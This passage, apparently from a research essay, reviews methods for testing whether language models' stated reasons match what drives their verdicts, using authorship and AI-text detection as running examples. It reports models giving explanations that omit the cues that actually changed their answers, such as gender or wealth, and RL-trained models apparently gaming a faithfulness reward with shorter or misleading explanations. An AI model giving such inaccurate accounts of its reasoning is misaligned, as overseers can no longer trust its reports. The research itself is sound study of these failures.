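That result is less bad than it sounds, because it compares the best of 15 uncited details with the worst of three cited ones. With only three runs per detail, some of the 15 may score well by luck. In a second task, where the models rated how risky a prompt was, there was usually at most one uncited factor to compare, and the figure was 26%.

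Both scores count only changed verdicts, so they miss an edit that makes a model less sure without changing its answer. If the experimenter can see the model's probabilities, a finer measure is possible. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, used one on seven models that they had trained to say which of a set of programmers wrote a piece of code. They first ranked the tokens (the words and symbols a model reads) with Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to the output. They then calculated:

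necessity = exp( mean of [log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without the top tokens)] )

sufficiency = exp( mean of [−log P(y | only the top tokens)] )

A necessity score of 1 means that removing the tokens made no difference on average. If removing them cut the probability of the chosen author from 0.9 to 0.3 in every sample, the score would be 3. Higher necessity scores are better, whereas a sufficiency score of 1 is perfect and higher scores are worse.

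By these measures, the top 30% of tokens were necessary and sufficient for most of the models. The models output only an author, so this tested the importance scores, not stated reasons. The same formulas would work on the words that a rationale quotes, but neither includes a comparison with removing a random 30% of the tokens, even though any classifier might do poorly on a program with that much text missing.

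### Changing every year to 2026

The test of Opus 5.5's date argument did have a good baseline. Desai and colleagues found 190 documents that mention a year in a sample of 860: 76 fully human, 40 fully AI, and 74 in which an AI had written or rewritten human ideas. They changed every year to 2026 and gave both versions to four models. The table shows how many of each model's 190 verdicts changed after the edit, and how many changed when the model reread the unedited documents.

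| Model | Ideas: years edited | Ideas: rerun | Prose: years edited | Prose: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon, the edit made no more difference than a rerun. It had a strong effect on DeepSeek, at least on ideas, where 29 verdicts switched to "AI" and one to "human" after the edit, compared with eight and three on a rerun.

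If a model treats an old date as a sign of a human author, removing the date should push its verdicts towards AI. Nearly all of DeepSeek's changed verdicts went that way, which wouldn't happen if the changes were random. Its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%, so the years had been helping it. Its accuracy on prose rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.6%, presumably because an old year is misleading when an AI has rewritten an old text.

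Opus 5.5's verdicts, by contrast, apparently didn't depend on the dates it cited. But the researchers edited every document in the sample that mentions a year, whether or not Opus 5.5 had cited the year. Opus 5.5 may not have cited dates for most of the 190 verdicts, and including those verdicts would hide an effect on the few for which it did.

A rough calculation suggests that removing the year had little effect. The sample had 229 fully human documents. Opus 5.5 argues from a date in 9.5% of such texts in general, which would be about 22 of these. After the edit, only two of its verdicts on ideas and one on prose switched to "AI". Even if all of these were among the 22, removing the year changed fewer than one in ten of the verdicts it was supposed to support. A better test would edit only the documents where the rationale cites the date, and compare them with documents where a date is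 present but the rationale ignores it.

The edit also left other signs of age in place. Desai and colleagues didn't change years inside web addresses or the identifiers of scientific papers, and changing the year in a news report about the 2012 Olympics doesn't change the events it describes. So the test shows that Opus 5.5's verdicts rarely depended on the written year, but it is weaker evidence that they didn't depend on the text's apparent age. Reading the new rationales would help, because if they still include the claim that the text predates chatbots, the model must be inferring the text's age from something else.

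### Why the date argument went with mistakes

Opus 5.5's accuracy on AI-reworded human texts was 35.4% when it argued from the dates, down from 80.3%, which seems strange if the dates made so little difference. Desai and colleagues don't explain this, but a model that picks its arguments to suit its verdict would produce the same pattern.

Suppose a model reads 100 old human texts that an AI has reworded, each containing an old date. The model judges them by their wording alone and gets 80 right. For the 20 it wrongly calls human, the date supports the verdict, and the model cites it in 13 of the rationales. For the 80 it correctly calls AI, the date counts against the verdict, and the model cites it in only seven. Accuracy among the 20 texts whose rationales cite the date is therefore 7 out of 20, or 35%, although the date never affected a verdict. If the dates were changed to 2026, the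 model could no longer use that argument, but it would still make the same mistakes.

The numbers in this example are invented to match the real ones, but the effect is hard to avoid. The reason "This text is older than chatbots" supports the answer "human", so on AI-written texts it will mostly appear with wrong answers. Light editing would strengthen this pattern. In the lightest version of one dataset, the AI changed a median of 2% of the words. A text changed that little still reads like an old human document, so a model would tend both to call it human and to mention the date.

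The date may still have misled Opus 5.5 in a few cases. The 190 edited documents included 74 of this kind. If old dates had often caused the model's mistakes on them, several prose verdicts should have switched to "AI", but only one did.

### Cutting a text down and rewriting it

Experimenters can also remove a whole kind of evidence. Desai and colleagues tested how often a model could name a co-author of a paper from its topic alone, using 34 recent papers on language processing that Pangram labels as human-written. Opus 5.5 named a co-author of 12% of them (four papers) from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

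So topic accounts for some of Opus 5.5's success, but probably not all of it. If the model cited only sentence rhythm for one of these papers, that explanation would be suspect, because the title and abstract were often enough for it to name an author. But the conditions differed in more than the amount of text. For the two shorter inputs, the researchers asked for two people who work on the problem, said they were not asking who wrote the paper, and accepted either name. Allowing two names makes a correct answer more likely, but the different question may make it less likely. The abstract also contains some of the authors' prose, and the full text adds self-citations as well as style. Across a larger set of 120 papers, Fable 5.2 named a co-author for 72% of those with self-citations and 42% of those without.

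Paraphrasing a text removes the author's style but keeps the content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author harder to recognise without changing the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author. On a set of private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, and only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers. This suggests that a rationale citing an author's phrasing is more believable for a review than for a paper.

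However, paraphrasing also adds Argon's style to the text. Models could name the author of only 1–4% of the public reviews that Pangram labels as AI text. Some of the drop after paraphrasing could therefore come from the added AI style, although the small drop for papers shows that AI rewriting doesn't always hide the author.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) removed more kinds of information in a task where a classifier had to identify which of five chatbots wrote a response. They trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each chatbot, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

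| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bold text | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each altered version, so the table measures cue validity (what information remains in the text), not cue use (what the original classifier relied on). The fourth row therefore doesn't show that the original classifier ignored word order. A classifier trained on normal sentences might fail badly on shuffled ones, even though the shuffled words contain nearly all the information needed for the task.

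The table also shows how much the evidence overlaps. A classifier can identify the chatbot from the words without their order, or from the meaning without the original words. Formatting alone is also a strong clue. If a rationale cites one of these cues, the cue may well be valid, but removing it would often leave a good classifier with plenty of other evidence for the same answer.

### When several cues point the same way

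Overlapping evidence can make a removal test give the wrong answer. Suppose a model looks for three cues in an anonymous column: spaced dashes, a favourite phrase and British spelling. Each is worth 2 points towards a certain writer, and the model names her if the total is at least 3. If all three cues are present, removing any one leaves 4 points, so the model still names her and the test wrongly suggests that it didn't use that cue.

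| Cues present | Total | Does the model name her? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | Yes |
| Any two | 4 | Yes |
| Any one | 2 | No |
| None | 0 | No |

Removing any one cue leaves 4 points, so the verdict stays the same and the cue's necessity is 0. Keeping only one cue leaves 2 points, so the verdict changes and the cue's sufficiency is also 0. The three cues are the entire basis of the verdict, so a rationale that listed them would be completely faithful, even though testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered.

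Removing cues in groups solves this, because taking out any two brings the total down to 2 and changes the verdict. It makes sense to start by removing everything the rationale cites at once. If the verdict changes no more often than when the unaltered case is rerun, the rationale has left out something that was enough to produce the verdict without the cited cues. If it changes more often, the experimenter can remove smaller groups to see which cues were responsible.

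Measuring confidence also helps, because removing one cue lowers the total from 6 to 4 even though the verdict doesn't change. In the year test, the models estimated what fraction of each text an AI had produced, from 0 to 1, and an estimate of 0.5 or more counted as "AI". If changing the years moved an estimate from 0.05 to 0.3, the count of changed verdicts wouldn't show it. Comparing the estimates would have made the test more sensitive.

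Official decisions often have overlapping reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied language models that explain decisions made by fixed rules, so the real reasons were known exactly. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had assets above the limit and owned a home, either of which rules out admission. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets in response, it would be refused again because it owned a home.

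Arunkumar shows that changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse such a decision only if those facts include part of every independent reason for it. In six of the seven rule systems he tested, when a refusal had two or more reasons, fixing only one of them almost never reversed it. A removal test would therefore count a true reason as irrelevant. A sufficiency test would catch that reason in the housing case, where each fact is sufficient alone, but both tests fail for the column.

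#### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, give each cue its average effect over all the combinations of other cues that might be present. Let v(S) be 1 if the model names the writer when only the cues in the set S are present, and 0 if it doesn't. With n cues in total, the value of cue i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

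where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of cues in S.

This is easier to picture as adding the cues to a bare text one at a time, in every possible order. In the example, the second cue added always changes the verdict, because it raises the total from 2 to 4. Three cues can be added in six orders, and each cue comes second in two of them. Each cue therefore gets a value of 1/3, and the three values add up to 1.

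The values don't show how the cues work together. In the housing case, the assets and the home would each get 1/2, since whichever fact comes first is enough for a refusal. They would also each get 1/2 if a refusal required both. To find out whether one cue could substitute for another, an experimenter still has to look at the individual combinations.

The other problem is the amount of computation. Keeping or removing each of three cues gives eight versions of a text, but 20 cues give more than a million, and each version may need several runs. Experimenters therefore usually remove the cues in a random selection of orders and estimate each cue's average effect.

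Models probably differ in how much they rely on overlapping evidence. Dipongkor and colleagues found that the four smallest code models they tested spread importance fairly evenly over many kinds of token, while larger ones concentrated it on a few, such as variable names or keywords. They argue that spreading importance made models harder to fool, because each kind of edit left most of the evidence intact. If so, removing one cue at a time would identify the fewest necessary cues in the models that spread importance most widely.

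### Edits that change too much

An edit can also change a verdict simply because it makes the text strange. For example, the year edit turns a war that lasted from 1914 to 1918 into one that lasted from 2026 to 2026. A model might reasonably take this for a chatbot's mistake. Some of DeepSeek's 29 switches to "AI" could have happened this way, even if it had not relied on old dates in its original verdicts.

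Replacing a cue usually distorts the input less than deleting it. Pawar and colleagues preferred to swap a client's details for other realistic values because blanking them with "UNKNOWN" might itself influence the recommendation. When they compared the methods on two models, swapping the first-cited factor changed the answer 62% of the time and blanking it 53%. The first-cited factor was the most necessary under both methods, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

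Retraining on altered text, as Sun and colleagues did, is another remedy for strange inputs. Shuffled words aren't unusual inputs for a classifier trained only on shuffled words. But retraining produces a different classifier from the one whose outputs needed explaining, and outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model such as Claude from scratch.

Many edits also change several cues at once. Rewriting a sentence to remove a favourite phrase may change the sentence's length, punctuation and tone. The usual remedy is a control edit of the same kind and size that leaves the cue in place. For the year test, the researchers could have changed each old year to a different old year. If DeepSeek had switched to "AI" just as often, its verdicts would have depended on the editing itself rather than on the age of the text.

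Pawar and colleagues ran a control like this in their prompt-rating task. When they replaced the first-cited risky passage with another of the same kind, such as one jailbreak attempt with another, the model's risk score changed 31% of the time. With a contrasting replacement, it changed 71% of the time. So the kind of risk mattered, but a good part of the 71% may have come from the particular wording or small score changes that a rerun would also have produced.

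The size of an edit can also affect the verdict. When Dipongkor and colleagues altered programs to fool their models, removing comments was among the most effective changes, and they attributed this to the number of tokens it affects. An experimenter who removed a programmer's comments and saw the verdict change might wrongly conclude that the model had relied on commenting style. It would be fairer to compare the result with that of removing the same amount of other code.

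A computer can check edits to code. Dipongkor and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the programs, ran the results through the programming site LeetCode to confirm that they still worked, and used a parser to confirm that the intended change was made. There is no such test for whether edited prose keeps its meaning, so researchers need people or another model to compare the versions. Trying several edits of the same cue also helps, as does adding the cue to texts that lack it. If a model really treats an old date as proof of a human author, inserting one into AI text should switch some of its verdicts to "human".

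*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could make up its explanation from the answer alone, so a rationale may be right by luck even when the verdict clearly depends on the cited cue. Suppose Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek had both learned to write that a 2015 date shows that a person came up with the ideas. The year test suggests that this stock sentence would often be true of DeepSeek's verdicts but rarely of Opus 5.5's.

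## Counterfactual tests: comparing stated reasons with what changes the answer

A removal test removes only cues that the model cites, so it can show that those cues didn't affect the verdict, but it can't identify what did. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter can change any part of the input, whether or not the model has ever cited it, and then checks whether the change affected the verdict, the rationale, or both.

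A counterfactual test can show that a model left out a cue that affected its answer or cited one that didn't. Over many inputs, it also gives a score for how well the model's stated reasons match what influences its answers. Many inputs are needed because a model that cites punctuation in every rationale will sometimes be right, and a single case can't distinguish it from a model that cites punctuation only when it matters.

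### Inserting a word and looking for it

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the simplest version of this test. They trained a helper model to insert words into a question so that another model's answer would change. They counted that model's explanation of its new answer as unfaithful if it didn't include the inserted words. The helper found such explanations for up to 46% of the questions in a dataset, and also inserting words at random raised the maximum to 59%.

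These figures count the questions for which a search found at least one unfaithful explanation, so they don't mean that half of all explanations were unfaithful. The model was also small by today's standards, and the researchers had trained it to imitate explanations written by people, who may have solved the questions differently from the model.

A model can pass this test by repeating the whole question in its explanation, because the inserted word will always be there. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore proposed a correlational version, which checks whether a model mentions influential words more often than uninfluential ones. They measured the influence of an insertion by how far it moved the model's probabilities for the possible answers y:

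influence = ½ Σ | P(y | edited input) − P(y | original input) |

This is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model switches completely from one answer to another.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B. A text describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the model has to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. At first the model answered that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model's probability for "it follows" rose from 0.2% to 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and did not mention the building or its colour.

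Few people would have guessed that "greyish" mattered, so an experimenter who tried only sensible-looking cues would have missed it. The same is likely true of many authorship cues.

### Working out phi for 100 edits

The correlational test requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues instead recorded whether the answer changed and correlated that with whether the model mentioned the word being tested. In their experiments, this correlation between two yes-or-no variables, called the phi coefficient, accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlational score. The 2023 measure, the share of influential words that the model mentions, accounted for 9%.

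Suppose a model has to identify who wrote a set of texts, and an experimenter makes 100 edits to those texts, each adding one cue, such as British spelling. After each edit, the experimenter records whether the model names a different author and whether its new rationale cites the cue.

| | Rationale cites the cue | Rationale doesn't cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
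| Verdict didn't change | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

In the top-left cell, the cue changed the verdict and the model cited it, as a faithful rationale should. The 20 cases in the top right are omissions, in which the added cue apparently changed the verdict but the model gave other reasons. Rerunning the unedited text would also have changed some of these verdicts, however. In the bottom left, the model cited a cue that made no difference, unless overlapping evidence hid a real effect. In the remaining 50 cases, the cue had no effect and the model didn't cite it. A high count is expected in this cell because any readable rationale leaves out most features of a text.

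Phi multiplies the two cells where citation and influence agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

φ = (20 × 50 − 20 × 10) / √(40 × 60 × 30 × 70) = 800 / 2,245 ≈ 0.36

A perfect score is 1, and 0 means that the model cites influential cues no more often than others. The model cited 20 of the 40 influential cues. It cited 30% of cues overall, so it would have cited about 12 of the 40 if citing had nothing to do with influence. Its rationales therefore contain some information about what influenced it, but a reader who relied on them would miss half of the cues that changed the verdict.

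Phi also depends on how often the edits have an effect, which isn't a property of the rationales. The model in the example cites 50% of influential cues and 17% of the others. On one of the question sets that Siegel, Heess and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. If influential cues were that rare in the example, the same citation rates would give a phi of about 0.10.

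Short explanations also get better scores when few words influence the answer, because nearly every extra word that a longer explanation mentions had no effect. To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and measured how well it separated influential from uninfluential words across that range. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

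Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that the more capable ones were more faithful on every measure. This is encouraging, but the trend may not carry over to authorship tasks. As they point out, their questions were about common sense, where the reason that changes a good model's answer is usually one that a person would also give. In an authorship task, a capable model may well rely on something that no person would think to cite.

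### Changing whole concepts

Explanations usually refer to something broader than a word, such as a job candidate's age or a writer's tone. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the effect of changing a whole concept. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was described as a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other as a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials.

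They then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same. The 54-year-old was now a woman, and the model chose her 70% of the time. Its explanations never cited gender in either version. More than 80% cited traits or skills in both versions, while 62% and 72%, respectively, cited age.

Because the model cited age and skills, a removal test would have examined those and not gender. The swap doesn't show that age and skills were irrelevant. They may have had opposite effects that roughly cancelled out, so each needs a separate edit.

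To apply the idea to many questions, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions that removed or swapped one concept at a time. They ran the tested model 50 times on each version. The effect of a concept is the average, over the edited versions x′ of a question x, of

D( P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They also counted how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered, for the edited versions and the original. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two figures across the concepts in a question. Because a question may contain only three or four concepts, they used a statistical model that pools information from all the questions in a set.

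On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. There were only 30 questions of each kind, and the uncertainty is too large to rank the models. GPT-3.5's range on the social bias questions, for example, is 0.42 to 1.00.

One question in Matton and colleagues' study describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, citing the ambiguity of the situation. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed to its refusals, but its explanations never cited it. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training.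 Similarly, when Fable 5.2 refused to name Reddit users, the harm it cited was the same on the route where it usually answered.

Another question was about a 19-year-old patient with signs of an eating disorder. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept did (an effect of 0.32), but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

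This method can find an omission only if the missing concept is on GPT-4o's list. For a newspaper column, GPT-4o would presumably list the topic, the tone and perhaps the punctuation. If the model being tested recognises the writer by how often she begins a clause with "which", the list may not include that habit, and the model's rationales could score well while leaving out the main cue. Random word insertions don't depend on anyone's ideas about what matters, but most of them don't change the answer.

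### Using the rationale to predict the next answer

If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will answer when the question changes slightly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a score on this idea. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer. It then has to guess how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the predictor's accuracy, the score is

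normalised simulatability gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without).

For example, predictors guessed Claude Opus 4.5's answers correctly 74.0% of the time without its explanations and 81.4% of the time with them. The explanations therefore added 7.4 of a possible 26.0 percentage points, a gain of 28%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations misled predictors on average.

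Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, both questions in each pair came from real datasets and differed in at most two features. This avoids unnatural inputs, such as a sentence with a randomly inserted adverb, and lets two features change together, unlike tests that change one concept at a time.

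All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 reached 34.7%. The average gain was much lower on moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions worse (−30%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to do nothing and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

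For the models with published figures, 6% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. Some of those predictions would probably have been wrong without the explanation too.

#### Explanations borrowed from another model

A gain doesn't prove that a model has special knowledge of itself, because any sensible account of the answer might help the predictor. To check this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family was 30.2–35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0–33.2% with the borrowed ones. The advantage of a model's own explanation was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

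They see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. The advantage appears in all five families, but it is small. An explanation written by another model produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain that the model's own explanation did, so most of the gain came from something another model could write without access to the first one's workings.

The explanations may still be true. Two models may both use chest pain and age to judge heart disease, so one model's explanation can be true of the other. Another possibility is that explanations make predictors less likely to guess that an answer changed when it didn't. When the first model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation guessed that it had changed in 17–39% of cases, depending on the predictor, compared with 12–20% for predictors with an explanation.

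Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a reading test in which the predictor guessed a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Explanations that three small open models wrote after answering raised the predictor's accuracy by only 3–4 points, while step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering raised it by 18–24 points. Again, much of this gain wasn't specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the predictor was guessing Llama 3's own answers, and still by 18 points on average when it was guessing the other models' answers.

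In the same study, a one-line note identifying the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer, according to a perturbation method, raised the predictor's score by 10–17 points. So this measured cue helped the predictor more than the reasons the model gave afterwards.

In tests by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, the Qwen 3 models' final explanations helped predictors more than the models' reasoning did, perhaps because the reasoning was about five times as long and its important parts were harder to find.

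An authorship version would need a fixed list of candidates, since the score is designed for classification. The predictor would see a column, the author the model named and the model's rationale. It would then guess whom the model would name for an altered version of that column or for a different column. The predictor might recognise the writer without the rationale, but comparing its guesses with and without the rationale accounts for that.

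The test with borrowed explanations would be especially useful here. If two models recognise a writer by different cues, one model's rationale should predict the other's verdicts poorly. If the rationales are interchangeable, they probably contain general knowledge about the writer rather than information about how either model decided. The task of telling AI text from human text would provide many rationales to swap, since Opus 5.5, Sol and Argon nearly always reach the same verdict.

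### Asking a model to reverse its own verdict

An experimenter can also ask the model to edit the input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way, including o3 and GPT-4.1. Each model made a simple judgement, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, and was then asked to change the description so that its answer would be the opposite. The researchers showed the model the changed description in a new conversation to check whether its answer changed.

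They had already asked each model about every possible combination (1,920 for income), so they knew exactly where its answers switched and the smallest change that would switch them. That isn't possible with ordinary text, which can be edited in unlimited ways.

When the prompt asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary. o3 succeeded every time, and on average it exceeded the necessary change by 16% of the full range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked to change a house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest size allowed, 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Such extreme changes reveal very little about the standards a model uses to judge whether a house is expensive.

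When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. Their average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any of the three tasks.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failed edits. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were fairly stable, and 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, since o3 could always tell which of four descriptions was closest to the original. They then read 30 samples of reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1. In these samples, the model never tried to predict its own answer and treated the task as a question about some other classifier. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

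*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reports better results on text. Ten open models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences. The success rate was 12 points higher with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success.

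The film reviews may have been too easy a test of self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "great" will reverse almost any competent model's verdict on a review, so a model can choose that edit without knowing anything about itself. A good control would be to have a different model write the edits, as in the test with borrowed explanations. If those edits reversed the verdict just as often, success on this test would only show that the models understand film reviews.

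Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the models first identify the main reasons for their verdict and then edit the text based on those reasons. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they reversed the verdict less often than edits the models made freely. The prompt therefore made the explanations look better but made them a less reliable guide to the models' behavior.

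All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. In an authorship task, the experimenter might ask the model for the smallest edit to a story that would stop it from naming Joyce Carol Oates. The edit it chooses could reveal a cue that it never cites in its rationales, but the experimenter would have to limit the edit's size, because rewriting the whole story would also change the answer.

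### Training models to give the right reasons

A score that a computer can calculate can also be used to train models. In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used such a score to train two models with eight billion parameters each, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours those that earn a reward. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an inserted phrase that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the phrase would be right only half the time.

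The insertions were either single random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives phi scores before and after training on each kind. The new datasets contained question types the models hadn't seen in training.

| Model | Insertion | Test questions: before | After | New datasets: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
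| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hint | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | Hint | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The scores rose a lot on the kinds of question used in training. On new datasets, the improvement persisted for hints, especially in Qwen3, but almost disappeared for random words. Unlike random words, the hints followed a short list of templates, so a model could learn to recognise that type of sentence and mention it wherever it appeared.

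Training on one kind of insertion had little effect on scores for the other. The largest effect was in Llama, whose score on random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on hints. (The paper's text describes this as transfer from random words to hints, but its results table shows the reverse.) In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this on familiar material, but still didn't mention the influential words in their explanations.

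Part of the improvement may not be real. Before training, the researchers labelled which insertions were influential, but the model's answers could change during training. Cheah and colleagues warn that the scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted towards the old labels.

They also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models didn't start copying more of the question into their explanations, but they wrote shorter ones, particularly when they didn't mention an insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to include an uninfluential word by accident, and it gives the reader less information.

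One of their examples shows a subtler problem. The question is what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. The model first chose "give directions in an organized fashion". After the researchers inserted the nonsensical word "tutorially" before "organized", it switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would want to be concise "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word. But it doesn't reveal that the word made the model change its answer, and it gives a reason against the model's new answer.

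Siegel and colleagues had warned about this sort of result. A model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts those words, or to report its reasons accurately except where people would disapprove of them. If developers trained a model on edits to dashes and spelling, we could no longer infer much about its other rationales from a high score on those edits. Developers would need to keep whole categories of cue out of training and test the model on those.

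### Editing one habit of style

None of these studies asked models to identify the source of a text. In the closest experiment, Desai and colleagues replaced every year with 2026. Comparing which verdicts changed with which rationales cited a date would give a phi score for dates.

A date is an easy cue to test because it appears in one or two places in the text, it has many realistic alternatives, and a rationale that relies on it will probably include the word "date" or the year. Habits of style are harder to edit one at a time. Here is how an experimenter might change three of them.

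| Habit | Edit | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variety | Replace "colour" with "color", "travelled" with "traveled" and so on, from a fixed list | Names and quotations, such as "Labour Party" |
| Serial comma | Add or remove the comma before "and" in lists of three or more | Commas between clauses, and lists whose meaning would change |
| Dash spacing | Add or remove the spaces around dashes | The length of the dash, hyphens and number ranges |

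A short program can make the spelling and spacing edits, and comparing the two files will confirm that nothing else changed. These edits are therefore less prone to unintended changes than the concept edits in *Walk the Talk?*, where GPT-4o rewrote the question and sometimes made errors. A person needs to check the comma edits, because a comma can change the meaning. "She thanked her editors, Kim and Ravi" can mean that Kim and Ravi are the editors, but adding a comma after "Kim" makes it more likely that they are two other people.

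The bigger difficulty is that stylistic habits tend to occur together. If the experimenter Americanises the spelling of a British column, it will still contain "flat", "queue" and "at the weekend". Few writers produce that mixture, so a model that changes its verdict might be responding to the mixture instead of the spelling. Dashes have the same problem. Publishers who put spaces around dashes often use a shorter dash than those who don't, so removing the spaces around a short dash gives a form that neither group uses much. Testing all four combinations of length and spacing shows whether spacing matters by itself or only together with length.

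Swapping a nurse's gender has no such side effect, since both versions describe ordinary candidates. The swap also changed the model's usual choice, which a single comma rarely does. A column may contain only one list of three items. If 5% of style edits change the verdict, the experimenter needs about 800 edits to get the 40 influential ones in the phi example.

The model's answer would change more often if the experimenter gave it two candidates and chose texts on which it is nearly undecided, but the result would then apply only to close cases. If the model's probabilities are available, the experimenter can measure small shifts in them and use the correlational score instead of phi.

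It is also harder to tell whether a rationale cites a habit of style. A computer can search an explanation for "greyish", but a rationale based on spaced dashes might refer to "her distinctive punctuation" or "a British editorial feel". Counting such phrases as mentions would credit the model for remarks that fit almost any writer, while rejecting them would penalise it for being brief. The experimenter should settle the rule in advance, and whoever applies it shouldn't know which verdicts changed.

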